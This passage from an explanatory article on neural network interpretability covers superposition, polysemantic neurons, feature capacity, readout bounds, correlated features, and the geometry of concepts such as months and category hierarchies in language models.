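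The ReLU makes these crowded codes work. Suppose only one feature is present, at strength 1. In a code of opposite pairs, the readout for the feature's partner is −1, which the ReLU turns into the correct value of 0, and the other readouts are already 0. In the pentagon, the two features on the far side get −0.81, which the ReLU also turns into 0, but the two neighbours get 0.31, which is a false signal.

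A negative bias can remove the false signal. If the network lengthens every direction so that its inner product with itself is 1.45, and sets the bias to −0.45, a feature at full strength reads 1 and its neighbours read 0. But weak features then read too low; one at strength 0.5 reads 0.28. The trained networks did the same to a lesser degree, with a small negative bias and slightly longer directions.

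Sparsity determines how often several features are present together. If each of the five features is absent from 90% of inputs, two or more are present in only 8% of inputs. If each is absent from 80%, this rises to 26%. Interference from several features can add up, and a feature that is present can also lose part of its own signal to the others. At 80%, the extra errors outweigh the benefit of representing the fifth feature.

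In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five neurons, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A network without the ReLU stored only the five most important features, however sparse they were. With the ReLU, sharing began among the less important features and spread to the most important ones as the features became sparser.

### Why a linear reader gains nothing from sharing

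The one-neuron example from the first section shows the effect of the ReLU. Suppose "French" raises the neuron's activity by 1, "dog" lowers it by 1, and each is present in a fraction $p$ = 5% of texts. A ReLU reader fails only on the 0.25% of texts that contain both, and its total error of $2p^2$ is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for storing only "French".

A linear reader can't match this. The neuron's activity is 1 for French alone, −1 for dogs alone and 0 for neither. To detect French, a reader should output 1, 0 and 0 at these three activities, but no straight line passes through all three points. The best line is

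$$0.05 + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

which outputs 0.55 for French alone, 0.05 for neither and −0.45 for dogs alone. Half of the variance in the neuron's activity comes from "dog", however rare the two features are, so the line can explain only half of the variance of "French".

The linear reader's total error for both features is $p(1-p)$, or 0.0475. The error would be the same if the neuron stored only "French" and the reader always output the average value for "dog". So sharing doesn't reduce the error of a linear network, although it reduces the error of a ReLU reader by 90%.

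Importance matters as well as sparsity. Suppose that errors on "dog" count $v$ times as much as errors on "French". Dropping "dog" costs $vp$, while sharing the neuron costs $(1+v)p^2$, so sharing is better than dropping it if

$$p < \frac{v}{1+v}$$

If the features are equally important, this means each must be present in less than half of inputs. If "dog" is a tenth as important, the limit is about 9%. The best code is completely different on either side of the limit, so a small change in sparsity can change the code suddenly.

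Elhage and colleagues looked for such jumps by training ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The second feature was ignored, shared the neuron with the first, or had the neuron to itself, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. With three features and two neurons, importance also affected which features shared a dimension. If the third feature was important enough, it could get its own dimension while the other two shared the remaining one, pointing in opposite directions.

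Independent features can even share exactly the same direction. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath, in a comment published with the paper, analyzed a case with one neuron, two important features and no bias. If most inputs contain the features, both directions can point the same way, with weights of about 0.71. The neuron then stores the sum of the two strengths, and each readout gives half of that sum. This is a fair estimate when both features are usually present, but it gives two unrelated features an overlap of 1.

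### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much of a layer each feature gets, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, defined the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where the sum includes the feature itself. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality". A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2. Each corner of the pentagon has a capacity of

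$$\frac{1}{1 + 2 \times 0.31^2 + 2 \times 0.81^2} \approx \frac{2}{5}$$

The capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of neurons. The pentagon reaches this limit because its five features have a capacity of 2/5 each, which adds up to 2. Both features in the rotated code from the first section have a capacity of 1, although both neurons look mixed.

In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that capacities clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. Each value corresponds to a small group of directions spread out in a few dimensions, such as those pointing to the corners of a triangle or a tetrahedron. The groups are orthogonal to one another, so a feature interferes only with others in its group. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this geometry was at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

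The groups become distorted when the features differ. If one feature in the pentagon is more common than the rest, the other four directions move away from it, and if it is rarer, they move closer. Once it is rare enough, the network stops representing it and the other four directions form two opposite pairs.

If all the features are equally common and important, however, the task does not determine which ones are grouped together. Swapping two features between groups leaves the expected error unchanged, so the grouping must depend on chance events in training.

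### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues treated capacity as a limited total that a network divides among its features. At the best division, a little more capacity would reduce the error by the same amount for every feature that has only part of a dimension. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would reduce the total error. A feature gets a whole dimension if it is so important that it would still benefit more than the others with a whole dimension, and it gets none if even its first bit of capacity would help too little.

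They worked out the exact division for a network that has to calculate with its features. The correct answer is a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its importance. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs. A neuron that responds to two features therefore computes

$$(a x_1 + c x_2)^2 = a^2 x_1^2 + c^2 x_2^2 + 2ac\, x_1 x_2$$

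The squares are useful, but the product of the two features is interference. It vanishes whenever either feature is absent.

Whether sharing is worth this interference depends on the features' kurtosis, which measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and in this model sharing helps only when the features' kurtosis is higher. Suppose a feature appears in a fraction $p$ of inputs, always with the same size and equally likely to be positive or negative, and is zero in the rest. Its kurtosis is $1/p$, so sharing helps if fewer than a third of inputs contain the feature.

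For a kurtosis $k$ above 3, the best capacity for each feature is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

except that negative results become 0 and results above 1 become 1. Here $\lambda$ acts as the price of capacity, set so that the capacities add up to the number of neurons.

Suppose a model has three neurons and six features, and each feature is present in 5% of inputs, which makes the kurtosis 20. Five of the features have an importance of 1. The sixth gets a dimension of its own if its importance is above about 2.16, shares dimensions with other features if its importance is between about 0.16 and 2.16, and gets nothing if its importance is below about 0.16. If the kurtosis were 3 or lower, the three most important features would each get a dimension and the rest would get nothing.

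The features that share in this model form one large group instead of small groups like pairs and pentagons, so a feature can interfere with many others. In both toy models, rarity and importance determine whether a feature shares, but the number of partners it has differs between them. Predictions about a real network's groups would have to account for its architecture.

### The least possible overlap

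A layer with more features than neurons has to accept a certain amount of overlap, however well it arranges the directions. For $d$ directions of length 1 in a layer of $m$ neurons, the squared overlaps add up to at least

$$\frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

counting each pair twice, once from each side. For five features and two neurons, this is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. In the pentagon, each feature has squared overlaps of about 0.10 with each of its two neighbours and 0.65 with each of the two features on the far side, for a total of 1.5. Five times 1.5 is 7.5, so no other arrangement of five equally long directions can have less total overlap.

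The bound comes from the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which measure how much of the directions' total squared length lies along each of several perpendicular axes. The eigenvalues add up to $d$, and at most $m$ of them can be nonzero. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries in the table, and its smallest possible value is $d^2/m$, reached when $m$ eigenvalues each equal $d/m$. Subtracting the squares of the $d$ entries that compare a direction with itself gives the bound.

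If a linear reader uses the feature directions themselves as readout weights and there is no noise, the total overlap determines its error. With independent features that each have mean 0 and variance 1, the pentagon's total error is 7.5. Better weights reduce it to 3, which is the minimum for any linear reader ($d - m$). Storing two features and dropping the other three, as in the example of "French" and "dog", gives the same error of 3.

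In a large, crowded layer, carefully arranging the features' directions gives only slightly less total squared overlap than choosing them at random. For 10,000 features and 512 neurons, the minimum total is about 185,300, while random directions average about 195,300, or 5% more. Training can therefore hardly reduce the total, but it can still affect which features overlap. If the features are independent and alike in other ways, it doesn't matter which ones overlap.

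### What a later layer can read

The toy models minimise average error, so they can make large errors on rare inputs. Garg and colleagues studied a stricter requirement. Each feature has one fixed set of readout weights, and every readout must be accurate to within a chosen limit $\epsilon$ for every input with at most $k$ active features. The features' strengths can be anywhere between −1 and 1.

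The number of neurons then has to grow roughly as the square of $k$, because the interference from all the active features may have the same sign. One way to keep the total interference below $\epsilon$ is to make every overlap smaller than $\epsilon/k$, so doubling $k$ means halving the overlaps. With random directions, halving the largest overlap takes four times as many neurons. By the formula given earlier, a million features with ten active at once and an error limit of 0.25 need about 88,000 neurons. With 20 active at once, they need about 354,000.

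Other linear schemes can't do much better. Garg and colleagues proved that, apart from a constant factor, the number of neurons must be at least

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{d}{k}$$

According to Shi and colleagues, this holds when the error limit is fixed below 1/2, there are many features, and the number of active features is between two and roughly the logarithm of the total number of features.

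Sparse optimisation, which looks for an explanation that uses few features, can recover the strengths exactly with far fewer neurons, a number proportional to $k \log(d/k)$.

This also depends on the directions being suitable, which random ones usually are. Even directions spread out as evenly as possible can fail. For example, three directions at 120 degrees to one another add up to zero, so no reader of any kind can distinguish an input with all three features at equal strength from an empty one.

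The difference matters for a later layer because its computation is too simple to search for an explanation in a single step. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and applies an activation function such as the ReLU. Garg and colleagues showed that the bias and activation function do not significantly increase the number of features the layer can handle. So a layer can contain information that a long enough calculation could recover but that isn't available to the next layer's neurons.

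This is consistent with the example of "French" and "dog", in which the ReLU reduced the average error. The opposite pair fails whenever both features are present, so it doesn't meet the stricter requirement even for two active features. The average error still fell because only 0.25% of texts contained both.

For a trained network, the average error may matter more than the worst case. Interference from independent features partly cancels, so the number of neurons needed to keep the typical error constant grows only in proportion to $k$, even with a linear reader.

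Garg and colleagues also showed that linear reading requires each feature's direction to be nearly orthogonal to the readout weights for the other features, but the feature directions need not be nearly orthogonal to one another.

For example, suppose a layer has orthogonal directions of length 1, and we add a neuron whose activity every feature raises by 3. The overlap between any two directions, rescaled to length 1, rises from 0 to 0.9. But if every readout gives the new neuron zero weight, the readouts don't change. A large overlap between two concepts therefore doesn't by itself show that later layers confuse them, because it may come from a shared component that those layers don't use. However, Garg and colleagues showed that limiting the vectors' length also limits how unusual their arrangement can be.

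### Sharing when there is room

Neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than lack of room. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists some, including the rotated code and features that the network doesn't represent as directions. Random starting weights are another possible cause, and they can make directions overlap even in a layer with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

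In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) studied a network similar to that of Elhage and colleagues, but with at least as many neurons as features. Every input contained exactly one feature. Training also penalised the neurons' total activity, which encouraged the network to represent each feature with few neurons.

At first, each feature has a small random weight on every neuron. Leaving interference aside, a positive weight $w$ changes at a rate proportional to

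$$(1 - L^2)\,w - \lambda$$

where $L$ is the length of the feature's direction and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The first term comes from the benefit of reading the feature correctly, and it is larger for larger weights. The penalty is the same for all of them. Weights above $\lambda/(1-L^2)$ therefore grow, and weights below it shrink.

This threshold rises as the direction approaches its full length. With a penalty of 0.01, the threshold is 0.1 when $L^2$ is 0.9 and 0.5 when $L^2$ is 0.98. More and more weights fall below it, until the feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

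Two features have the same strongest neuron at the start with probability $1/m$. For $d$ features there are about $d^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of such collisions is about

$$\frac{d^2}{2m}$$

With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features share a neuron, even though at least nine-tenths of the neurons represent no feature.

About half of the collisions don't last, because the two features have weights of the same sign and each causes a false signal in the other's readout. Training then reduces both weights, and at least one of the features must rely on another neuron. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs. The ReLU removes the negative signal, as it did for "French" and "dog", so training doesn't separate the features. This leaves about $d^2/4m$ shared neurons, or 25 in the example.

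Lecomte and colleagues tested the formula by training networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell as the formula predicts, from about 64 in the narrowest layer to about 4 in the widest.

Extra neurons therefore affect the two causes differently. The table shows what the calculations predict for 1,000 features.

| Neurons | Features that can't have their own neuron | Neurons shared by accident |
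|---|---|---|
| 500 | At least 500 | Formula doesn't apply |
| 1,000 | 0 | About 250 |
| 10,000 | 0 | About 25 |
| 250,000 | 0 | About 1 |

Features no longer have to share neurons once a layer has one neuron for each feature. But for accidental sharing to be rare, the layer needs a number of neurons closer to the square of the number of features, which is impractical for a network with many features.

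### Doubts about the accidental account

In the experiment, sharing never caused an error because no input contained two features. One commenter predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much less common, and might disappear, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most pairs of unrelated features would seldom occur together in practice, but they agreed that someone should test this.

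A rough calculation suggests that rare features could keep sharing a neuron, while common ones would be under more pressure to separate. If two features are each present in 1% of inputs, sharing a neuron adds an expected error of only 0.0002, so the pressure to separate them is weak. Gradually moving one of them to a free neuron would also temporarily increase the penalty, because a direction of length 1 split equally between two neurons has a total activity of 1.41 instead of 1.

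The penalty is also a weakness of this explanation, because networks used in practice rarely have one like it. Lecomte and colleagues suggested that activation functions or a step that rescales a layer's activity might also favour storing a concept in a single neuron, but they did not test this. Their 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, adds that noise in the neurons can also lead to accidental sharing.

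The mechanism doesn't fit the best-known polysemantic neuron very well, because cats and cars both raise that neuron's activity, whereas the accidental pairs that last have opposite signs. A neuron whose activity can't fall below zero can't hold such a pair. Elhage and colleagues' opposite pairs also need neurons whose activity can be negative. Lecomte and colleagues point out that sharing could also be harmless if the two features never occur in the same context and the network can use the context to tell them apart.

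Another observation about the same classifier favours lack of room over accident as the explanation for sharing. As described in the previous section, the network spreads a car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. In the accidental account, each feature ends up on a single neuron, so the car feature would have shared just one dog neuron. This is only one case, and the calculations don't rule out accidental sharing elsewhere in the network.

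Lecomte and colleagues also suggested undoing accidental sharing by duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. They hoped that each copy would take over one of the features. Success would not show why the features had shared a neuron, because an extra neuron could also help a network that was short of room.

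### Would another training run pair the same features?

If features share neurons by accident, training the network again from different random weights should produce different pairs. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, two features that share a neuron in the first run have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of sharing one in the second. It would be surprising if even one of the 25 accidental pairs in the example above appeared again.

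Lack of room leads to nearly the same prediction if the features are equally common and important. Suppose 1,000 features form 500 opposite pairs. A second run that paired them at random would repeat only half a pair on average. Comparing training runs therefore can't distinguish the two causes, but it can show whether something about the features themselves influences which ones share.

Even many repeated pairs would not prove that meaning matters. In Elhage and colleagues' model, features of similar importance are more likely to share, so the same pairs might recur because both features are moderately important. A fair test would compare related and unrelated pairs of features that are equally common and equally important to the network's task.

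In 2024, Wes Gurnee and co-workers made a broader comparison, using GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's random starting weights. Only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. This fits the idea that chance largely determines what each neuron responds to.

However, the comparison matched whole neurons rather than pairs of features. Suppose two networks both put "cat" and "dog" on one neuron, but the first adds "invoice" and the second adds "violin". The two neurons might respond too differently to count as a match, even though both networks paired the same animals. To detect this, researchers would have to identify the same features in each network and count how often a pair that shares a neuron in one also shares a neuron in another.

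## How relations between concepts change the best code, 2022 to 2026

The toy features in the previous section were independent, so their meaning could not influence which ones shared a neuron. Features of real photographs and texts are related, and those relations change how much the features interfere when they share a neuron.

### Two related features in one neuron

Suppose again that one neuron has to store two features. Each is present in a fraction $p$ of inputs, and both are present in a fraction $q$. The value of $q$ is 0 if the features are mutually exclusive, $p^2$ if they are independent, and $p$ if they always occur together. The expected squared errors below are for features that are either present or absent, and they come from a simple calculation rather than a published result.

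As before, opposite directions read through a ReLU cause errors only when both features are present, so the cost is $2q$.

If the features have the same direction, the reader can assign half of the neuron's activity to each. This is correct when both are present or both are absent. When only one is present, the reader outputs 0.5 for each, and the squared errors add up to 0.5. This happens in a fraction $2(p-q)$ of inputs, so the average squared error is $p-q$.

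The third option is to store one feature and always read the other as absent, which costs $p$. For $p$ = 0.1, the costs are:

| Relation between the features | $q$ | Opposite directions | Same direction | One feature kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Independent | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Usually together | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The ratio $q/p$ is the chance that the second feature is present when the first one is. Opposite directions are better than a shared one if this ratio is below 1/3, and worse if it is above. Even strongly associated features can therefore do better with opposite directions. Suppose each feature is present in one input in 1,000, and a fifth of the inputs that contain one also contain the other. The two then coincide 200 times as often as independent features would, but opposite directions still give half the loss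 of a shared one.

When two features share a direction and only one is present, the neuron's activity does not indicate which one, a drawback that is not visible in the total loss. If "cat face" and "cat legs" share a direction, a later layer can use this neuron to detect part of a cat in the photograph, but not to distinguish the face from the legs.

The calculation doesn't include similarity in meaning. Similarity could matter indirectly if mistaking a cat for a dog did less harm than mistaking a cat for a car, but the calculation counts all errors equally.

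### Correlated features in toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on correlated and anti-correlated features. Features in a correlated set were present or absent together, as fur, ears and eyes might be in photographs of animals, but their strengths varied independently. Only one feature in an anti-correlated set could be present at a time.

With two correlated pairs and two neurons, the networks gave the features in each pair orthogonal directions. With two anti-correlated pairs, the features in each pair got opposite directions. With three correlated pairs, two neurons no longer had room to keep the features in every pair orthogonal. The features in each pair got neighboring directions instead, and the six directions formed a hexagon, which six independent features would not have formed.

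When the active features had even less space, the networks merged a correlated pair into one direction, keeping the sum of the two strengths and discarding the difference. With three pairs and two neurons, no pairs merged when the features were present in fewer than about 5% of inputs, and all three merged when they were present in 25% to 50%.

A calculation for two pairs of features and two neurons shows why merging suits common features. Suppose each pair is present with probability $p$ and feature strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One code makes the features in each pair orthogonal and places each opposite a feature from the other pair. It makes errors only when both pairs are present, and its expected error is $\tfrac{2}{3}p^2$. The other code merges each pair into one neuron and reads both features as the pair's average strength. It makes errors whenever a pair is present,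 and its expected error is $p/6$. The first code is therefore better when $p$ is below 1/4. At $p$ = 0.05, its expected error is about 0.0017, compared with 0.0083 for merging. At $p$ = 0.5, merging has half the expected error of the first code.

A larger test used ten neurons and twenty features, split into two bundles of ten. The directions within each bundle were nearly orthogonal, so an input with only one of the bundles caused hardly any interference. Elhage and colleagues suggested that if real networks do the same, researchers could study one kind of input at a time as though its features did not overlap.

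In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, correlations between features strongly influenced which ones shared neurons, so separate training runs might repeatedly group the same unrelated features. That would make it harder to detect polysemantic neurons by comparing networks, an approach they had considered that would work if the groupings were random.

The cat-and-car neuron fits this account only partly. Cats and cars belong to different bundles, so they could plausibly share a neuron, but this neuron also responds to both cat faces and cat legs. Based on the toy results, those two should share a direction only if there is no room for separate ones.

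### Features that exclude one another

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is present and could be confused with the other. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present and the readout has to detect both. A threshold can handle the first kind, because the true feature produces high activity and the other produces low activity. The second kind is harder because the readout has to treat medium activity from one feature the same as high activity from two, while still ignoring low activity from the wrong feature alone.

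Mutually exclusive features are never active at the same time, so their activations never interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of phrases of a fixed length. A text can mention both "social security" and "prime factors", but only one two-word phrase can end at any given word. A language model may need to recognise far more phrases than it has neurons, and it can do this by using a different combination of neurons for each phrase.

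They found this arrangement in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", but each also responded to many other things, some of them more strongly. The sum of the three neurons' activities separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words they observed. If each neuron responded to a random 1% of phrases, only about one wrong phrase in a million would excite all three. Hinton and colleagues' scheme for linking unrelated words to meanings relied on the same effect.

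Phrases also suit shared neurons because they are simple to detect and are either present or absent. Detecting that a text is in French may require adding up many small clues, and the result is closer to a probability than a yes or no. A weak signal from the true feature is then easy to confuse with a strong signal from an interfering one. Gurnee and colleagues also thought that context features like this might be important enough for a model to give each its own neuron.

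A context feature can let other features share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. If a text is always one or the other, and an earlier layer has already computed which, a later layer can use this context to interpret all 100 neurons.

A single ReLU neuron is enough for each meaning. Let $h$ be 1 if the shared neuron is active and 0 if not, and let $c$ be 1 for Python and 0 for a romance novel. Then

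$$\text{ReLU}(h + c - 1) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}(h - c)$$

detect the Python meaning and the romance meaning respectively. If the shared neuron is active in a Python file, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0, and in a novel the results are reversed. One extra signal thus allows 100 neurons to hold 200 features.

This arrangement is more like homonyms than opposite directions are, because listeners also use context to choose a homonym's meaning. Both features can raise the neuron's activity, so the arrangement also works for neurons whose activity cannot fall below zero, and it might explain why one neuron responds to both cats and cars. It fails on inputs that mix the contexts, such as a novel that includes computer code or a photograph of a cat on a car. The example shows that such a code is possible, but does not show that language models use it.

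### Words that help to reconstruct one another

The toy experiments used a few artificial correlations, whereas *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used real correlations between words. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after excluding common ones such as prepositions. Each input was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The training data contained about 1.6 million such lists.

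The network was an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it, like the one Elhage and colleagues used. Each word's readout is again its own signal, multiplied by the squared length of its direction, plus interference from the other words. This interference is noise when the words are independent, but it can contain useful information when they are related. Suppose two words always appear together and have the same direction, with a squared length of 0.5. Each word then supplies half of its own readout and the other word supplies the rest, so each readout is 1 when both words are present and 0 when neither is. This is the same-direction code from the start of the section, and it always reconstructs these two words correctly.

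Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. More generally, if the words' presence varies in only $m$ independent ways because some words can be predicted from others, a layer with $m$ neurons can reconstruct every word exactly, even without a ReLU. The interference supplies the part of each readout that the word itself does not. Real text only approximates this condition, because a few broad patterns, such as whether an article is about sport or science, account for much of the variation but not all of it.

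The word "Christmas" shows how interference can both help and hurt. When it was the only word in the list, the network's readout for it was 0.2 instead of 1. Words like "December" and "day" supplied more of the signal when present. For 81% of the test samples that contained "Christmas", the readout was better with interference than without. The ReLU and a negative bias kept the readout low when the related words appeared without "Christmas". As a result, the network was less sensitive to the word in unusual contexts.

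The effect was stronger for words about the Beatles. The network could hardly detect "Beatles" or the band members' surnames when each appeared alone, but in real articles its output explained more than half of the variation in whether they were present. Because this output is partly inferred from the surrounding words, it may help the network predict an ordinary article about the band, but it is poor evidence that the network detected a particular word.

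### Small weights and semantic clusters

Constructive interference also works with smaller weights, which is an advantage because many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. To suppress interference with a ReLU and still read each feature at full strength, a network needs directions with lengths close to 1, so the squared lengths for $d$ features add up to about $d$. A network that relies entirely on $m$ shared patterns needs a total of only $m$.

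With two words and one neuron, the opposite-direction code has a total squared length of 2, and the same-direction code has a total of 1. With 10,000 words and 200 neurons, the totals are 10,000 and 200. A network can also use a mixture of these two extremes.

Prieto and colleagues made maps that place words with similar directions near each other. With 200 neurons, words formed clear clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms. The science cluster contained smaller clusters for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 neurons, but returned when weight decay was added. Words clustered because they occurred in the same articles, which was the only information the network received about their meanings.

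A network can place a word in a meaningful cluster without representing that word accurately. Words formed meaningful clusters even when the network explained less than 30% of their variation. For example, the network might place an uncommon medical term among other medical words because they occur together, but lack the capacity to tell whether that term is present.

These results seem to conflict with those of Elhage and colleagues, whose networks gave correlated features orthogonal directions when they could. Much of the difference is probably due to the number of features per neuron. Those networks kept correlated pairs orthogonal when there were two features per neuron, and placed them side by side when there were three. With 10,000 words and 200 neurons, there are 50 words per neuron. Words also have many overlapping relations, whereas the artificial features belonged to separate bundles.

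An experiment with 12 artificial features supports this explanation. Each feature occurred most often with its two neighbours on a circle, as months might. With fewer than six neurons, the network arranged the features' directions in a circle, so related features overlapped. With six to ten neurons, it used pairs of opposite directions instead and suppressed interference with the ReLU. The change at six makes sense because 12 features form six opposite pairs, and six neurons are just enough for them. With 12 neurons, every feature had its own direction and the circle disappeared.

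The networks trained on Wikipedia used both methods at once. In a network with 800 neurons, a linear reader could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear reader. Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if a reader explained at least half of its variation. They do not have a complete mathematical account of when each method dominates, and their networks used the same weights for storing and reading, which real language models need not do.

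### The circle of months

The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order in the Wikipedia network. The text itself has this pattern, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. When Prieto and colleagues plotted the months using the word counts alone, they got much the same circle.

The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" were similar to those of the months they often occurred with. December therefore added to the readout for "Christmas", but the contributions of the twelve months nearly cancelled when all were present. A linear reader explained 98% of the variation in which months were present, although no two months had orthogonal directions.

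As Prieto and colleagues increased the number of neurons, the directions for the months became nearly orthogonal, while those for the Roman numerals I to X still overlapped in an ordered pattern. The same network can therefore encode two groups of related words differently, depending on how common the words are and how they occur together.

The definition of the feature matters here, as it did with Mondays and Tuesdays in the first section. In the comparison of codes, opposite directions do better for dates in January and dates in February, but Prieto and colleagues' features were closer to mentions of the two months, which often occur together.

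They reproduced the main results with text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where the days of the week formed a circle. A small two-layer language model, trained to predict which words had already appeared in a passage, also developed clusters and a circle of months. But that task is close to the original one, so this result is weaker evidence about models trained to predict the next word.

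### Maps that do not come from co-occurrence

A network can also learn similar directions for concepts that are uncorrelated in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on pairs of large American cities to predict which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. Although they designed the data so that no two cities were correlated, the network learned an accurate map of the country. A linear reader trained on some of the cities could locate the others, explaining 98% of the variation in their coordinates.

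The network arranged the cities this way because coordinates make the task easy. For example, it can compute that Denver lies south-east of Seattle by subtracting Seattle's coordinates from Denver's. Prieto and colleagues call longitude and latitude value-coding features, because the network represents a quantity. A presence-coding feature represents whether something, such as the word "January", is there. Nearby cities in the map have similar directions because their coordinates are similar, not because they appear together.

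To test whether the network used the coordinates, they replaced the rest of each city's representation, more than 90% of its dimensions, with an average. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates instead, accuracy fell to 22%.

A second network learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, much as a clock starts again after 12. It arranged the numbers in circles and used the sine and cosine of their angles. Its accuracy was 94% when only these values were kept and 3% when they were removed.

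So two circles that look the same can have different causes. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. This works for the cities, where co-occurrence cannot be the cause, but it is less conclusive for the months. A language model trained on ordinary text could learn a circle from how often people mention particular months together, from calculations such as "three months after November", or from both. Removing the circle and testing the model's date arithmetic would show whether the model used the circle for that arithmetic, but not why the circle formed.

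### Clusters and circles in language models

Researchers usually look for features in language models with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them. According to Prieto and colleagues, both Bricken and colleagues' 2023 work and a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Adly Templeton and co-workers found clusters of related features. If overlap were purely harmful, one would expect the features' directions to be spread as far apart as possible instead.

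Joshua Engels and colleagues reported circular features for the days of the week and the months of the year. The notes *feature manifolds*, on a personal website, explain that the team's method groups similar dictionary directions. The notes also describe later work by Alexander Modell and colleagues, which recovered the circle of weekdays and found a two-dimensional arrangement of colour names. They say it is unclear why the method has not found more features of this kind.

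Prieto and colleagues' results plausibly explain such clusters and circles, since language models compress many features and are often trained with weight decay. But nobody knows a language model's true features the way Prieto and colleagues know their 10,000 words, and a sparse autoencoder can create misleading clusters. Shi and colleagues describe how it may split one feature into several entries. If one "legal text" feature becomes separate entries for contracts, statutes and court rulings, their directions may be similar because all three represent the same feature.

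Good scores on standard tests do not rule this out. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. A convincing comparison would need a random baseline and evidence that the model treats the clustered features differently.

### Concept hierarchies and whitening

The lack of a random baseline led to a dispute over how language models represent hierarchies, such as animals, mammals and dogs. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Choe and colleagues extended their earlier theory of concept directions to categories with no natural opposite, such as "animal". They argued that levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal in the sense that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is at right angles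 to the vector for "animal". They also represented categories as polytopes, shapes with a corner for each member. They tested the theory on more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models.

They measured angles after whitening, the correction for correlations described in the first section. Whitening rescales the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated. Writing $x$ for a word's vector, $\bar{x}$ for the average and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, the whitened vector is

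$$\Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \bar{x})$$

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal in a space with many dimensions. They applied the same analysis to categories of random, unrelated words and found similar right angles and polytopes. Even a model's untrained, random word vectors gave the same geometry. Joy and sadness were also nearly orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

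Simple arithmetic shows why an invented category can pass the test. Suppose that whitening has made the vectors for "lamp", "treaty" and "onion" orthogonal, each with length 1. Let the direction $g$ of an invented category containing all three be their average. The inner product of $g$ with itself is 1/3, and so is its inner product with "lamp". Therefore

$$g \cdot (w_{\text{lamp}} - g) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

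Although the category for "lamp" is meaningless, the difference between "lamp" and that category is at right angles to the category, just as the theory predicts for "mammal" and "animal".

Whitening can make the vectors essentially orthogonal if there are at least as many dimensions as words. The Gemma model that Golechha and colleagues studied has 2,048 dimensions and many more words, so its vectors become only approximately orthogonal. Even random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. Small overlaps between real concepts are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a hierarchy, unless they are clearly smaller than the overlaps between random directions.

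The criticism applies to the evidence for orthogonality and does not show that language models lack hierarchies. It is especially relevant to whether related concepts overlap, because whitening removes correlations that could make them overlap. Even if "cat" and "dog" are nearly orthogonal after whitening, their original directions could overlap substantially.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) predicts that word vectors will reflect how often words appear near one another. The most important patterns of variation in these vectors should separate broad categories, and less important ones the narrower categories within them. The paper reports this arrangement in both word2vec, an older method for producing word vectors, and large language models. It concludes that hierarchical geometry is real and robust but need not come from exactly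 orthogonal concept directions.

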